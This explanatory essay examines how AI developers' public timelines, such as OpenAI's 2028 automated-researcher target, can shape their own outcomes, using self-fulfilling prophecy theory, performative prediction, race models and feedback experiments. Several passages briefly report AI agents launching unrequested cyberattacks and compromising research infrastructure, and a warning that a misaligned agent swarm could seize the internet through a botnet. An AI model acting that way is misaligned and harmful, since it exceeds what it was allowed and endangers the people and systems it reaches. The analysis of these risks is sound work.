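# When AI developers forecast the progress they themselves are driving

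## What AI developers predict, and how a prediction can change its own outcome

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, a system that can do much of the work of inventing better AI, by March 2028. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, announced this goal in October 2025, along with the goal of an "automated research intern" by September 2026. That September, OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that by its own measurements it had the intern and was making "strong progress" towards the researcher.

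OpenAI can influence whether its forecast comes true, unlike an astronomer predicting an eclipse. It decides how many chips and scientists to assign to the project and what will count as an automated researcher. Publishing a date also gives investors, job-seekers, rival companies and governments a reason to act now, which may speed up or delay the result. Many of the best-known forecasts about AI come from insiders in a similar position, meaning people who lead, work for or have invested in a developer. A developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

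The milestone is less clearly defined than the date. TechCrunch's *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028* gave the original wording as a system "capable of autonomously delivering on larger research projects". Fortune (2026) described a system that could set its own research questions. OpenAI's own text of September 2026 describes the researcher as working "under human supervision". These are different standards, and OpenAI will probably be the first to judge whether it has met one of them.

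OpenAI defined the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Yet in the six months before the announcement, more than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that two months after the announcement, OpenAI's agents were finishing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and failing 75% of the time at one kind of core coding. These results don't contradict the claim, because "under human direction" allows for help and the definition includes no success rate. But a stricter judge could have concluded from the same results that OpenAI had missed the goal.

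### The terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across most cognitive work, though definitions vary. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, uses the term for systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level across many domains. It also shows how much the choice of definition can change a forecast. In one large survey of AI researchers, the median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

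Some insiders think AGI is already here. In September 2026 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said of the company's new GPT-6 Astra model, "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition or a test. A test would not have settled everything, because scores can depend on the software around the model. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, Astra scored 62.7% with standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between steps. Altman has tried to avoid the problem. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*, he would rather aim for the automated researcher, and say what that means, than "satisfy everyone with a definition for AGI".

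A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run models. A scaling law is a measured relationship between a model's performance and the compute and data used to train it. Researchers train a series of increasingly large models, fit a curve to the falling error, and use it to estimate how a much larger model would perform. The curve shows roughly how much ten times the compute would improve performance, but not when anyone will have that much compute. That depends on chip supply, electricity and money, and money depends partly on what investors expect. Even a timeline based on a good scaling law therefore includes a guess about human decisions.

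### Five kinds of statement that pass for forecasts

News reports tend to use "forecast" or "prediction" for anything an insider puts a date on. The words cover at least five different things, which need to be treated differently.

A prediction, in the strict sense, states what the speaker believes will happen. Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, now expects AGI within two to three years. If AGI has not arrived by 2030, he will have been wrong. By contrast, almost no outcome could refute Pachocki's claim that it is "possible" that superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability, is less than a decade away.

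A conditional prediction says what will happen if a condition is met. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made one in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September 2026 essay arguing that developers should slow down. Amodei (2026) claims that if slowing down gave developers an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability, and they used the time on alignment (getting AI systems to behave as intended), the risk of something going seriously wrong would fall greatly. The claim is hard to score because no one will find out whether he was right if nobody slows down. But Sarma and colleagues want more predictions of this form, because a probability alone gives a government little information about whether its own actions would change the odds.

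OpenAI's March 2028 date is a target. When Altman announced it, he wrote "We may totally fail at this goal", as quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. A company can set a target it expects to miss in order to stretch its staff, so the date is more direct evidence of what OpenAI intends than of what it believes. It is still some evidence of belief, since few companies would publish a date they thought hopeless.

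In April 2026 OpenAI sent investors a memo about its computing capacity, which companies measure by the electric power their data centres can draw. According to Quartz's report on the memo, OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, about three times as much as the year before, and expected to have 30 by 2030. It expected Anthropic to have no more than seven or eight by the end of 2027. OpenAI argued that spending on infrastructure reinforces itself, because better models and hardware lower costs and the savings help pay for more infrastructure. Whether OpenAI reaches 30 gigawatts depends a good deal on whether investors believe the forecast, because their money would help pay for the expansion.

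Anthropic made its own pitch to investors in October 2026, when it filed an S-1, the document a company submits to American regulators before selling shares to the public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the core of the business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build the next AI, and reads the company as telling investors it will lose to rivals if it fails at this. But the law also requires companies to disclose what could go wrong. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors out of 335.

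Amodei's September essay also contains a warning, a forecast that its maker hopes will prove wrong. That summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei wrote of his "worry" that in 6–12 months a more capable swarm, if it were similarly misaligned, could take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Ortutay's short retelling keeps the timing but omits the condition about misalignment.

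Statements often change kind like this when people repeat them. Altman had hedged the same announcement with "may totally fail", but The Information called it a "very specific prediction" of what OpenAI "expects to have". OpenAI has also blurred the line between target and prediction. In June 2026 it published a plan in which AI systems may be doing a considerable share of research alongside its own staff by March 2028. That is a prediction, and it is milder than the original target. *奥特曼押注2028* (2026), an article on Altman's "bet on 2028" from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, adds that the plan came out on the day OpenAI confidentially filed to sell shares, and doubts that this was pure coincidence. The timing doesn't prove a motive, but the same date has now served as a target, a prediction and, quite possibly, part of a pitch to investors. An outsider who hears only "OpenAI forecasts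 2028" cannot tell which of these to assess.

### What leading insiders say now

The table gives a dated statement from each of five prominent sources. Hassabis and Shane Legg, another co-founder of Google DeepMind, both work there but mean different things by AGI. Hassabis means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, and has proposed a demanding "Einstein test", in which an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 would have to derive general relativity. Legg's "minimal AGI" is an AI that can do the cognitive things people can typically do. Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026) reports his latest odds. The entry for Elon Musk, who founded the developer xAI, is older than the others, and AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) has already scored it as missed.

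| Who | When stated | Milestone | Date or odds | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Altman, Pachocki) | October 2025, repeated September 2026 | Automated AI researcher | By March 2028 | Target |
| Hassabis | Second half of 2026 | AGI: human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities | Two to three years, so some time in the second half of 2028 or in 2029 | Prediction |
| Legg | November 2026 | "Minimal AGI": the cognitive tasks people can typically do | Over 50% before 2028; provisional estimate 65% | Prediction |
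| Amodei | September 2026 | A misaligned swarm of agents able to take over the internet with a botnet | 6–12 months, so about March to September 2027 | Warning |
| Musk | 2024 | AI smarter than any human | By the end of 2025 | Prediction, missed |

Averaging these rows would be misleading because the dates are for different things. Legg's date is earlier than Hassabis's largely because Legg sets a lower bar, and Amodei's is for a danger that AI could pose while still falling short of people at plenty of ordinary work. Some statements give no date. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, September 2026) reported that the company regards AGI as close, which could mean one year or ten. On the reliability of such forecasts, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that company leaders had been only a little too optimistic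 over the previous 18 months, while most other forecasters had expected too little progress.

### Forecasts that act on their own outcome

The idea that a prediction can cause what it predicts is much older than AI. The sociologist Robert K. Merton named it the self-fulfilling prophecy in 1948 and explained it with a bank run. A rumour spreads that a sound bank is about to fail, and depositors hurry to withdraw their savings. Like any bank, it has lent out most of its deposits, so it cannot pay everyone at once, and it fails. The depositors need not be foolish, because once enough others are withdrawing their money, it is sensible to do the same. The people who spread the rumour can then cite the failure as proof that they were right.

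Merton reserved the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for beliefs that start out false. That is too narrow for AI, because nobody knows whether OpenAI's date would have been right if OpenAI had kept it private. A more useful definition is a forecast that comes true at least partly because someone made it. Merton also noted the opposite, a self-defeating forecast, which fails or comes true late because people acted on it. Amodei's botnet warning is meant to be one. His November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposes legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds ever better successors without human direction. If September 2027 passes without an internet-wide botnet, Amodei may have overestimated the danger, or developers and governments may have acted on his warning.

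Amodei himself has used Merton's idea in its strict sense. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) calls the belief that doom is inevitable both false and self-fulfilling, presumably because people who think nothing can help will not try.

The bank run is an imperfect model for AI because belief alone can empty a bank in an afternoon, whereas a forecast can affect AI development only through people and equipment. It can do this in four main ways. A forecast that powerful AI is near can persuade investors to fund the chips and data centres that would bring it nearer. It can draw scientists and engineers to AI developers, or into work on AI safety, when they might have done something else. Companies and governments that think a rival is close may speed up to avoid coming second. Lawmakers may pass rules that slow development, or hold off for fear of losing a lead. The first three effects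 mostly bring the date forward, but regulation can work either way, so evidence is needed to determine the direction of the overall effect. How strong such feedback must be before it matters is a theoretical question.

The other difference from Merton's bank is that a developer forecasting its own product controls much of what decides the result, whereas the people spreading rumours about the bank had no direct control over its money. In July 2026, after agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service on which it ran training, and it later paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks. That control has limits. When new security rules in August cut the computing allotted to its Astra models by 59% in a week, OpenAI's researchers used other models instead, which made up for about 85% of the reduction.

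Suppose OpenAI presents an automated AI researcher in March 2028, and independent testers agree that it is one. The forecast may have been right because OpenAI had seen unpublished results and scaling laws that outsiders had not, and read them correctly. OpenAI may also have chosen the date and then moved chips and staff to meet it. Or the forecast itself may have helped by bringing in money and talent that would otherwise have gone elsewhere. All three could be true together, and the success alone would not show how much each contributed.

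A developer's past forecasts may have come true through a mix of its knowledge, its control over the work, and other people's belief in the forecasts, and that mix affects how reliable its next forecast will be. Knowledge should also help with questions the developer does not control, such as what a rival's models will be able to do. Control helps only with forecasts about the developer's own projects, and only while the budget lasts. The effect of other people's belief can stop when they stop believing, and may then reverse.

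The same problem affects evidence that looks independent of what insiders say. Sarma and colleagues count capital investment among the inputs with predictive value, because it "reflects informed bets by actors with skin in the game". That is reasonable if investors reached their view separately. But if they invested because developers told them AGI was near, their investment partly reflects the developers' forecast, and an outsider who counts both is counting some of the evidence twice.

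## What theory says about forecasts that affect their own outcome

People can make a forecast wrong by acting on it. A forecaster who expects this can publish a corrected date, but people will react to that date too, which calls for another correction, and it isn't obvious that the corrections ever end. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, showed that a public forecast of human affairs can still be correct when people react to it, and the economist Herbert Simon showed the same for election polls that year. Some social scientists had suspected this was impossible after Merton's essay on self-fulfilling prophecies.

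### Why a correct public forecast usually exists

Their argument works for any quantity that depends on what people expect, such as the number of years until some AI milestone. A square graph can illustrate it. The horizontal axis shows the published forecast, from 0 to 50 years, and the vertical axis shows the actual wait on the same scale. Forecast and wait are equal along the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. A curve represents the public's reaction, showing the actual wait that would follow each possible forecast.

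The diagonal runs from the bottom left corner of the square to the top right, so the curve can't start below it or end above it. A curve that runs from one edge to the other without a break must therefore touch the diagonal somewhere. A forecast at that point is self-consistent, meaning that it comes true once published. The full proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends the same reasoning to many interacting quantities.

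The argument needs a bounded range and a curve without jumps. The range is easy to bound by counting every wait of more than 50 years (including "never") as 50. Jumps are a bigger problem. Suppose a government will restrict AI training only if the leading forecast is under five years, and that the milestone would take eight years with restrictions and four without. Any forecast under five years then leads to a wait of eight years, and any other forecast leads to a wait of four, so no forecast is correct. The closest is five years, which is off by one year.

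If thousands of investors each had a slightly different threshold, their combined reaction would be close to a smooth curve. AI depends on fewer and larger actors, so a jump is plausible. Uncertainty adds another difficulty, because a forecast must then give the right probabilities. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

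When a self-consistent forecast exists, there may be several. Suppose investment depends so heavily on what people believe that a forecast of five years attracts enough money to reach the milestone in five, while a forecast of thirty attracts so little that it takes thirty. Either forecast would prove correct, so a developer that everyone believed could announce whichever it preferred and be right. A correct forecast can also describe a bad outcome. In Merton's bank run, the prediction that the bank will collapse is self-consistent, as is the prediction that it will be fine.

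In *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, Palacio-Vera (2023) traces the difference to how people respond to each other. "Trackers" do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run. "Hermits" do the opposite, like drivers who avoid the road they expect everyone else to take. With enough hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is. If nearly everyone is a tracker, a public forecast that people fully believe can be correct even when no correct private forecast exists, and the main obstacle is credibility. Investors in AI data centres probably behave partly like trackers, since a half-built project is worth much less if the other lenders pull out.

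The theorem also gives no method for finding the self-consistent forecast. The forecaster would need to know the whole curve, including how far people will believe the announcement, and Palacio-Vera points out that forecasters may never learn it. Even small errors can matter. He describes 1964 work by the economist Rothschild on farm markets, where growers plant according to the price they expect. Price swings died away when the public forecast was perfect, but the market never reached equilibrium when the forecast was imperfect.

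A forecaster who doesn't know the curve can instead learn from repeated predictions. Kakade and Foster, in *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium*, studied a repeated game in which players choose their actions after seeing a public prediction. The predictor adjusts its stated odds to match the frequencies it observes. Its predictions are then often close to a Nash equilibrium, where nobody would gain by changing only their own choice. AGI, under any given definition, arrives only once, so a forecaster can revise the predicted date as chip orders and test results come in, but can't check it against a long run of arrivals.

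### A linear example

A straight line makes the sizes easier to see. Let x be the published forecast and y the actual arrival, both in years from now, with

y = c + bx.

Suppose the actual arrival date is y = bx + c, where x is the published date. The feedback strength, b, is how far the actual date moves when the published date moves by one year, and c covers everything else that affects arrival. Setting y equal to x gives the self-consistent forecast, c / (1 − b).

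Suppose c = 4 and b = 0.5. The self-consistent forecast is 8 years, since 4 + 0.5 × 8 = 8. If a developer announces 4 years instead, the milestone arrives in 4 + 0.5 × 4 = 6 years. The announcement brings arrival forward by two years, perhaps by attracting money, but the milestone still arrives two years later than announced. So a forecast can speed up progress without coming true, and a missed date doesn't show that the forecast had no effect.

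Now suppose c = 12 and b = −0.5, as might happen if forecasts of early arrival mostly lead to regulation. The self-consistent forecast is again 8 years. Announcing 4 years delays arrival to 12 − 0.5 × 4 = 10 years, six years later than the developer forecast.

In general, a forecast that is d years earlier than the self-consistent one makes arrival b × d years earlier and misses by (1 − b) × d years. The miss is therefore smaller than d when feedback is positive and larger when it is negative. In both examples the developer's forecast was four years earlier than the self-consistent one, but someone scoring it afterwards would record a miss of two years with positive feedback and six with negative feedback.

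The "two years earlier" is relative to what would have happened if the developer had announced 8, not if it had said nothing. The equation doesn't cover that case. If a developer says nothing, investors and rivals will still form some expectation from leaks, job advertisements or other people's forecasts.

As b approaches 1, the self-consistent forecast becomes very sensitive to small errors in b. With c = 1, the forecast is 10 years if b is 0.9 and 20 years if b is 0.95. At b = 1, every forecast is correct if c is zero, and no forecast is correct otherwise. When b is close to 1, two well-informed forecasters could agree about chips, algorithms and everything else in c but publish dates a decade apart because they disagreed slightly about how the public would react.

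### Stable forecasts and best forecasts

Computer scientists study this problem too, because software that makes predictions often changes what it predicts. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call such predictions performative and give the example of a bank that judges a loan applicant to be risky and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Their framework covers whole probability distributions, whereas the 1954 proofs dealt with a single number, and it separates two things a forecaster might want.

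D(θ) is the distribution of outcomes that follows when the forecaster publishes θ. A forecast θ is *stable* if no other forecast would have a smaller expected error on outcomes drawn from D(θ), so the forecaster would have no reason to change it after seeing the outcomes it produced. It is the counterpart of the self-consistent forecast. The *best* forecast is the one with the smallest expected error when each forecast is judged against the outcomes it would itself produce.

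The stable forecast and the best forecast can differ, as a version of the paper's biased-coin example shows. Suppose the chance of heads is 60% plus one fifth of whatever chance the forecaster announces. The stable forecast is 75%, because 60 + 75/5 = 75. But if the forecaster's penalty is the squared error, the best forecast is about 83%, which is overconfident because the true chance is then only about 77%. It still has a smaller expected squared error than the stable forecast (0.183 against 0.188), because announcing 83% instead of 75% makes heads more likely and the outcome easier to predict.

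If forecasts of AI progress work like the coin example, a developer that wanted only a good forecasting record would have some reason to exaggerate, even if it had no shares to sell. This problem doesn't arise in the linear example, where the forecast moves the date without changing how predictable it is, and the stable and best forecasts are both 8 years. The stable and best forecasts differ when publishing a date also changes how predictable the date is, for instance because a company commits its budget to meeting it.

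Perdomo and colleagues also worked out when repeated updating settles down. The forecaster publishes a forecast, observes the outcomes, publishes the forecast that would have suited them best, and so on. If the penalty for error is smooth enough and curves upward everywhere, updating converges on a single stable forecast provided that

ε < γ/β.

Here ε measures how far outcomes shift when the forecast changes by one unit. γ is a lower bound on how sharply the penalty curves upward, and β is an upper bound on how fast the penalty's slope changes as the forecast or the outcome changes. With squared error, γ and β are equal, and in the linear example ε is the absolute value of b. The condition becomes |b| < 1, so a one-year change in the published date must move the actual date by less than a year.

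Suppose the developer in the linear example keeps correcting its forecast, and no time passes between corrections. With b = 0.5, it announces 4 years, learns that this would lead to arrival in 6, announces 6, learns that this would lead to 7, and continues to 7.5 and 7.75, approaching 8. With b = −0.5, the forecasts alternate below and above 8: 4, 10, 7, 8.5, 7.75. In both cases, each correction halves the remaining distance to 8. Every forecast in the first sequence would bring arrival forward compared with announcing 8, although from outside the sequence would look like ordinary over-optimism by a company that keeps having to push its date back.

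With b = −1.5 and c = 20, the self-consistent forecast is still 8, but each correction moves the forecast further from it. A forecaster who starts at 7 goes to 9.5, then 5.75, then 11.4. Smaller steps can help. A forecaster who started at 7 and moved only 40% of the way towards each new estimate would reach 8 in one step. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, describes methods that slow retraining down to prevent large jumps between rounds. When b is above 1, smaller steps only delay the drift, because each new estimate is further from the self-consistent forecast than the one before, on the same side.

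Settling on a stable forecast doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable forecasts are close to the best ones when feedback is weak and the penalty is well behaved. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) refers to an example, with feedback between half the convergence limit and the limit itself, where methods that look for a stable forecast end up at the one with the largest expected error.

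*Performative Prediction* assumes that publishing the same forecast at two different times produces the same distribution of outcomes, an assumption that fits AI badly. OpenAI's March 2028 date is unlikely to have the same effect every time the company repeats it. Investors can't unbuild a data centre when the forecast changes, and an audience that has watched several dates slip may stop reacting. In the linear example, b changes from one forecast to the next.

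### Races between developers

The curve used so far describes how the public reacts, but not why. Race models supply one reason, the fear that a rival will develop advanced AI first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is the standard starting point.

In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between zero and a maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. Otherwise there is a disaster, which is worth 0 to everybody. A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − e to every other team, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team values a rival's success as much as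 its own, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and his co-authors then look for the Nash equilibrium under different assumptions about what the teams know. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Range of capability and enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability 0 to 2, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
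| Capability 0 to 0.5, enmity 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In both rows, disaster is least likely when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. A team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether cutting corners would change the result, but it does know that cutting corners makes disaster more likely if it wins. Once teams know their own capability, the weak ones take risks to catch up. If everyone's capability is public, the danger comes from close races, in which the leader drops precautions because it can see a rival just behind. Armstrong and colleagues call this the curse of too much information, but more information isn't always worse. In the lower row, teams that know only their own capability are in more danger than teams that know everyone's. With five teams instead of two, the 0% in the top row rises to 60%.

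According to a footnote in the 2013 paper, AI research at the time was close to the case of total ignorance. Organisations knew what resources they had, but not how hard AI would be to build or which route would lead to it. Scaling laws and confident timelines are attempts to supply that knowledge. If they and the model are both right, publishing them does harm apart from any effect on when AI arrives.

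But the model's strongest result depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed it for a race between two states. In their version a state's chance of winning is

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)),

where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718…, k₁ is the state's own capability minus its safety, k₂ is its rival's, and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. When m is 1, a lead of half a point gives a 62% chance of winning. When m is 6, the same lead gives 95%. As m grows without limit, their results for public information match those of Armstrong and colleagues.

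Emery-Xu and colleagues found that making capabilities public has two opposing effects. Some states discover that they are far apart and compete less, while others discover that they are nearly level and cut back on safety. In the high-enmity case they plot, making capabilities public is more dangerous than letting each state know only its own, but only when m is above about 6, meaning that small leads are worth a lot. Below that, making them public is safer.

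*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) makes another change, which reverses the lesson about information more thoroughly. It models two firms that keep advancing until each decides to stop for good, with a risk of disaster that depends on how far the leader has gone. At first both firms prefer to continue whatever the other does. Later each would rather stop, but only if its rival stops too, which is roughly the position that Hassabis and Amodei each described in January 2026. If each firm sees at once when the other has stopped, the race ends no later than the point where the percentage gain in profit from advancing against a stopped rival no longer exceeds the rate of disaster. A firm is willing to stop there because its rival will see it stop and do the same.

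If the news travels slowly, the firms go further, and if it travels slowly enough, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. When trust is so low that each firm thinks it likely enough that the other is a "crazy type" that will never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is middling, faster news doesn't always help, because each firm may be tempted to wait for the other to go first.

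Fudenberg and Koh's results differ from those of the 2013 model partly because the competitors get different information. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, teams learn how capable their rivals are and then choose once, with no chance to respond to each other. Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn what their rivals are doing and can react. A published timeline gives rivals some of both kinds of information. "We expect to have it by 2028" suggests that the company is close and that it has no plan to stop before then. The models give no single answer on whether hearing this makes rivals more dangerous.

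### Where arrival dates enter

None of this involves a belief about when AI will arrive. *Racing to the Precipice* models the order in which teams finish, but not the dates. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest, outside their equations, that states expecting rapid progress probably also think the race is decisive. They point to the atomic bomb. In 1939–40, estimates of the uranium needed ran from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing key results. By 1942 the range had narrowed and spending was rising fast. The link is plausible but need not hold, because a field can also move quickly through unpredictable breakthroughs, which would make a small lead worth less.

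Other models include time, but as a fact rather than a belief that an announcement could change. *To regulate or not* (2019) fixes in advance the number of development steps needed to reach AI supremacy, and lets teams that ignore safety complete them faster. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), the expected arrival date depends on how firms divide their resources between speed and safety. Giving each firm more resources always brings that date closer, but whether it also makes disaster more likely depends on the size of the market. In this model, a bold forecast that attracts investment should therefore speed up arrival, but could raise or lower the risk of disaster.

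Timelines affect strategy directly in Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Two countries choose in each round between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects risk. In every round there is a fixed chance, q, that one of them reaches AGI, and until then both earn interim returns from ordinary AI. With the paper's symbols rearranged, and with each country committed to one pace throughout, mutual caution holds when

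G × q / (1 − q) < L.

If a country accelerates alone and AGI arrives in that round, the country gains G, which is the increase in its chance of being first times the advantage of being first, minus the shared harm from a riskier AGI. If AGI doesn't arrive in that round, L is the interim return the country loses by accelerating alone.

When G = 1 and L = 0.25, caution is stable only if q is below 20%. If both governments think AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, an average wait of ten years, neither gains by abandoning caution. If a forecast persuades them that the chance is 30%, an average wait of a little over three years, each gains by abandoning it. This case is the basis for the paper's conclusion that countries cooperate more easily when AGI is unlikely in any given round.

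The same inequality can also make short timelines favor caution. Suppose the harm to both countries is so large that accelerating leaves a country worse off when AGI arrives (G = −1), but is profitable before then because faster development brings in revenue (L = −0.25). Caution is now stable only if q is *above* 20%. While AGI seems far off, each country accelerates for the revenue, but a forecast that AGI is near gives both a reason to hold back. Whether short timelines cause racing or restraint therefore depends on what people think will happen when AGI arrives, and on whether accelerating is profitable before then.

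Abraham and colleagues model a race in which acceleration changes who reaches AGI first and how dangerous it is, but the probability q stays the same however hard the countries race. Their model therefore does not include a forecast that affects its own outcome. They list a changing q among the extensions for future work.

Suppose racing does change the date, so that arrival takes three years when both countries accelerate and ten when both are cautious. If governments race when they expect arrival soon and are cautious when they expect it later, a forecast of either three or ten years will come true if both governments believe it. If they respond the opposite way, a forecast of three years leads to arrival in ten, and a forecast of ten leads to arrival in three. With the same countries and the same technology, a forecast can therefore be self-fulfilling or self-defeating depending on how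 the governments respond to it.

### The sign and size of the feedback

Theory doesn't determine b, which has to be measured. To a first approximation, b is the sum of separate effects. If, for illustration, investment and hiring together contribute 0.2, rivalry another 0.2 and regulation −0.3, then b is 0.1, and a forecast four years earlier than AGI would otherwise have arrived brings it forward by about five months. If regulation contributed −0.5 instead, b would be −0.1 and the same forecast would delay AGI by about five months. In both cases, the developer's influence through its audience would be small compared with the error in its forecast, which would be 3.6 years in the first case and 4.4 in the second. At b = 0.8, the forecast would bring AGI forward by more than three years and miss by less than one.

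The value of b probably varies from forecast to forecast. A forecast from Altman may move more money than one from an academic, and a date two years away leaves less time to build a power station than a date ten years away. We also can't observe how the same world would have turned out after a different announcement. The evidence therefore has to come from each link separately: whether a forecast changes what people believe, whether they then act differently, and how far a given amount of extra money, talent or regulation moves the date. Later sections cover money, talent and regulation.

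## What controlled experiments show

Researchers can rerun a small market, unlike the development of AI, and change only what participants believe or how strongly those beliefs affect the result.

### A music market with false rankings

In an online experiment reported in *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), the sociologists Matthew Salganik and Duncan Watts showed some participants false download counts for songs. The 12,207 participants could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked. In most versions of the site, they could also see how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. Once a real ranking had formed, Salganik and Watts inverted it in some versions by swapping the counts of the most and least downloaded songs, the second and second from last, and so on. Another version kept the true counts for comparison.

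For most songs the false ranking was self-fulfilling, and songs that only appeared popular became popular. But the very best songs recovered over time, so the overall ranking did not stay inverted. Participants who saw false counts also downloaded fewer songs in total, presumably because the counts steered them towards songs they didn't like.

*Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes one way such a recovery can happen. Many people follow the crowd, but a substantial number choose what they think is best. Their choices give later arrivals a reason to do the same, and the better option gradually regains the lead.

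If AI works similarly, an overconfident forecast should more easily shift money between two approaches of about equal merit than rescue a bad one. But false optimism could have more effect in AI than in music, because downloads don't improve a song, whereas investment can improve a model and so create some of the quality that the optimists assumed. It could also have less effect, because a song succeeded in the music market if enough people chose it, while an automated AI researcher also has to work.

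### Markets where the forecast sets the price

In *Price stability and volatility in markets with positive and negative expectations feedback* (2009), Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues set up markets in which the price depended directly on participants' forecasts of it. They ran the experiment in Amsterdam in February 2003 with 78 people, mostly students, in 13 groups of six. In each of 50 rounds, participants forecast the price and earned up to half a euro for accuracy, or nothing if they were off by seven or more. They knew whether higher forecasts would push the price up or down, but they didn't know the formula and couldn't see each other's forecasts.

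Anufriev, Hommes and Philipse (2011), in *Evolutionary selection of expectations in positive and negative feedback markets*, give the price rule, which amounts to

price = 60 + b × (average forecast − 60) + noise.

The noise was small, with a standard deviation of half a point. The feedback strength b, here applied to a price instead of a date, was 20/21 (about 0.95) in seven groups. That resembles a share market, where people who expect a high price buy and so raise it. In the other six groups b was −20/21, as in a farm market where growers who expect a high price produce more and so lower it. The self-consistent forecast is 60 in both kinds of market.

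Suppose everyone forecasts a price of 30. With positive feedback, the price is about 31.4, so everyone is nearly right and earns 96% of the maximum. With negative feedback, the price is about 88.6 and nobody earns anything. Forecasters who share a mistake therefore notice it at once under negative feedback but have almost no way to see it under positive feedback.

With negative feedback, prices fluctuated for about five rounds and then settled near 60. With positive feedback, participants agreed much sooner, but on the wrong price. In *Market Psychology, Animal Spirits and Reflexivity*, Hommes (2013) describes a group that converged on a price of around 30 within two or three rounds, and calls such forecasts "almost self-fulfilling". None of the seven positive-feedback groups settled at 60 in 50 rounds. Prices swung widely in four groups. In the other three, prices were stable, with a standard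 deviation below 1 over the last 30 rounds, but 60 lay outside their price range.

*Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems* (Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues, 2004), the first report on the experiment, found that it took until round 4 with positive feedback and round 8 with negative feedback for most members of every group to forecast within 5% of the actual price. So participants became accurate sooner in the markets where the price was further from 60. Earnings were close to the maximum in nearly all groups of both kinds, and no one could have told from the forecasting records alone which groups had found the self-consistent price.

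#### Why the sign mattered so much

If everyone had forecast the previous price, the price's distance from 60 would have halved about every 14 rounds in both the positive and negative markets. The negative markets converged much faster than that and the positive ones more slowly, because people forecast differently in the two kinds of market.

If the group that forecast 30 splits the difference between that forecast and the price that followed, its next forecast in the negative market is 59.3, the midpoint of 30 and 88.6, which is almost correct after one step. In the positive market, the midpoint of 30 and 31.4 is 30.7, which barely improves on the first forecast. Forecasters there do better if they notice that the price is rising and expect it to continue. But when enough people extrapolate a rise, the price climbs past 60 until the trend weakens and they follow it back down.

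Anufriev and colleagues report that Heemeijer and colleagues found traces of both habits in the data. A simple rule based on recent prices and the participant's own last forecast described 40 of the 78 participants. Of these, 21 were in positive markets, and 15 of them gave significant weight to the latest price change, all expecting the trend to continue. Only 3 of the 19 in negative markets did, and two of those expected the trend to reverse.

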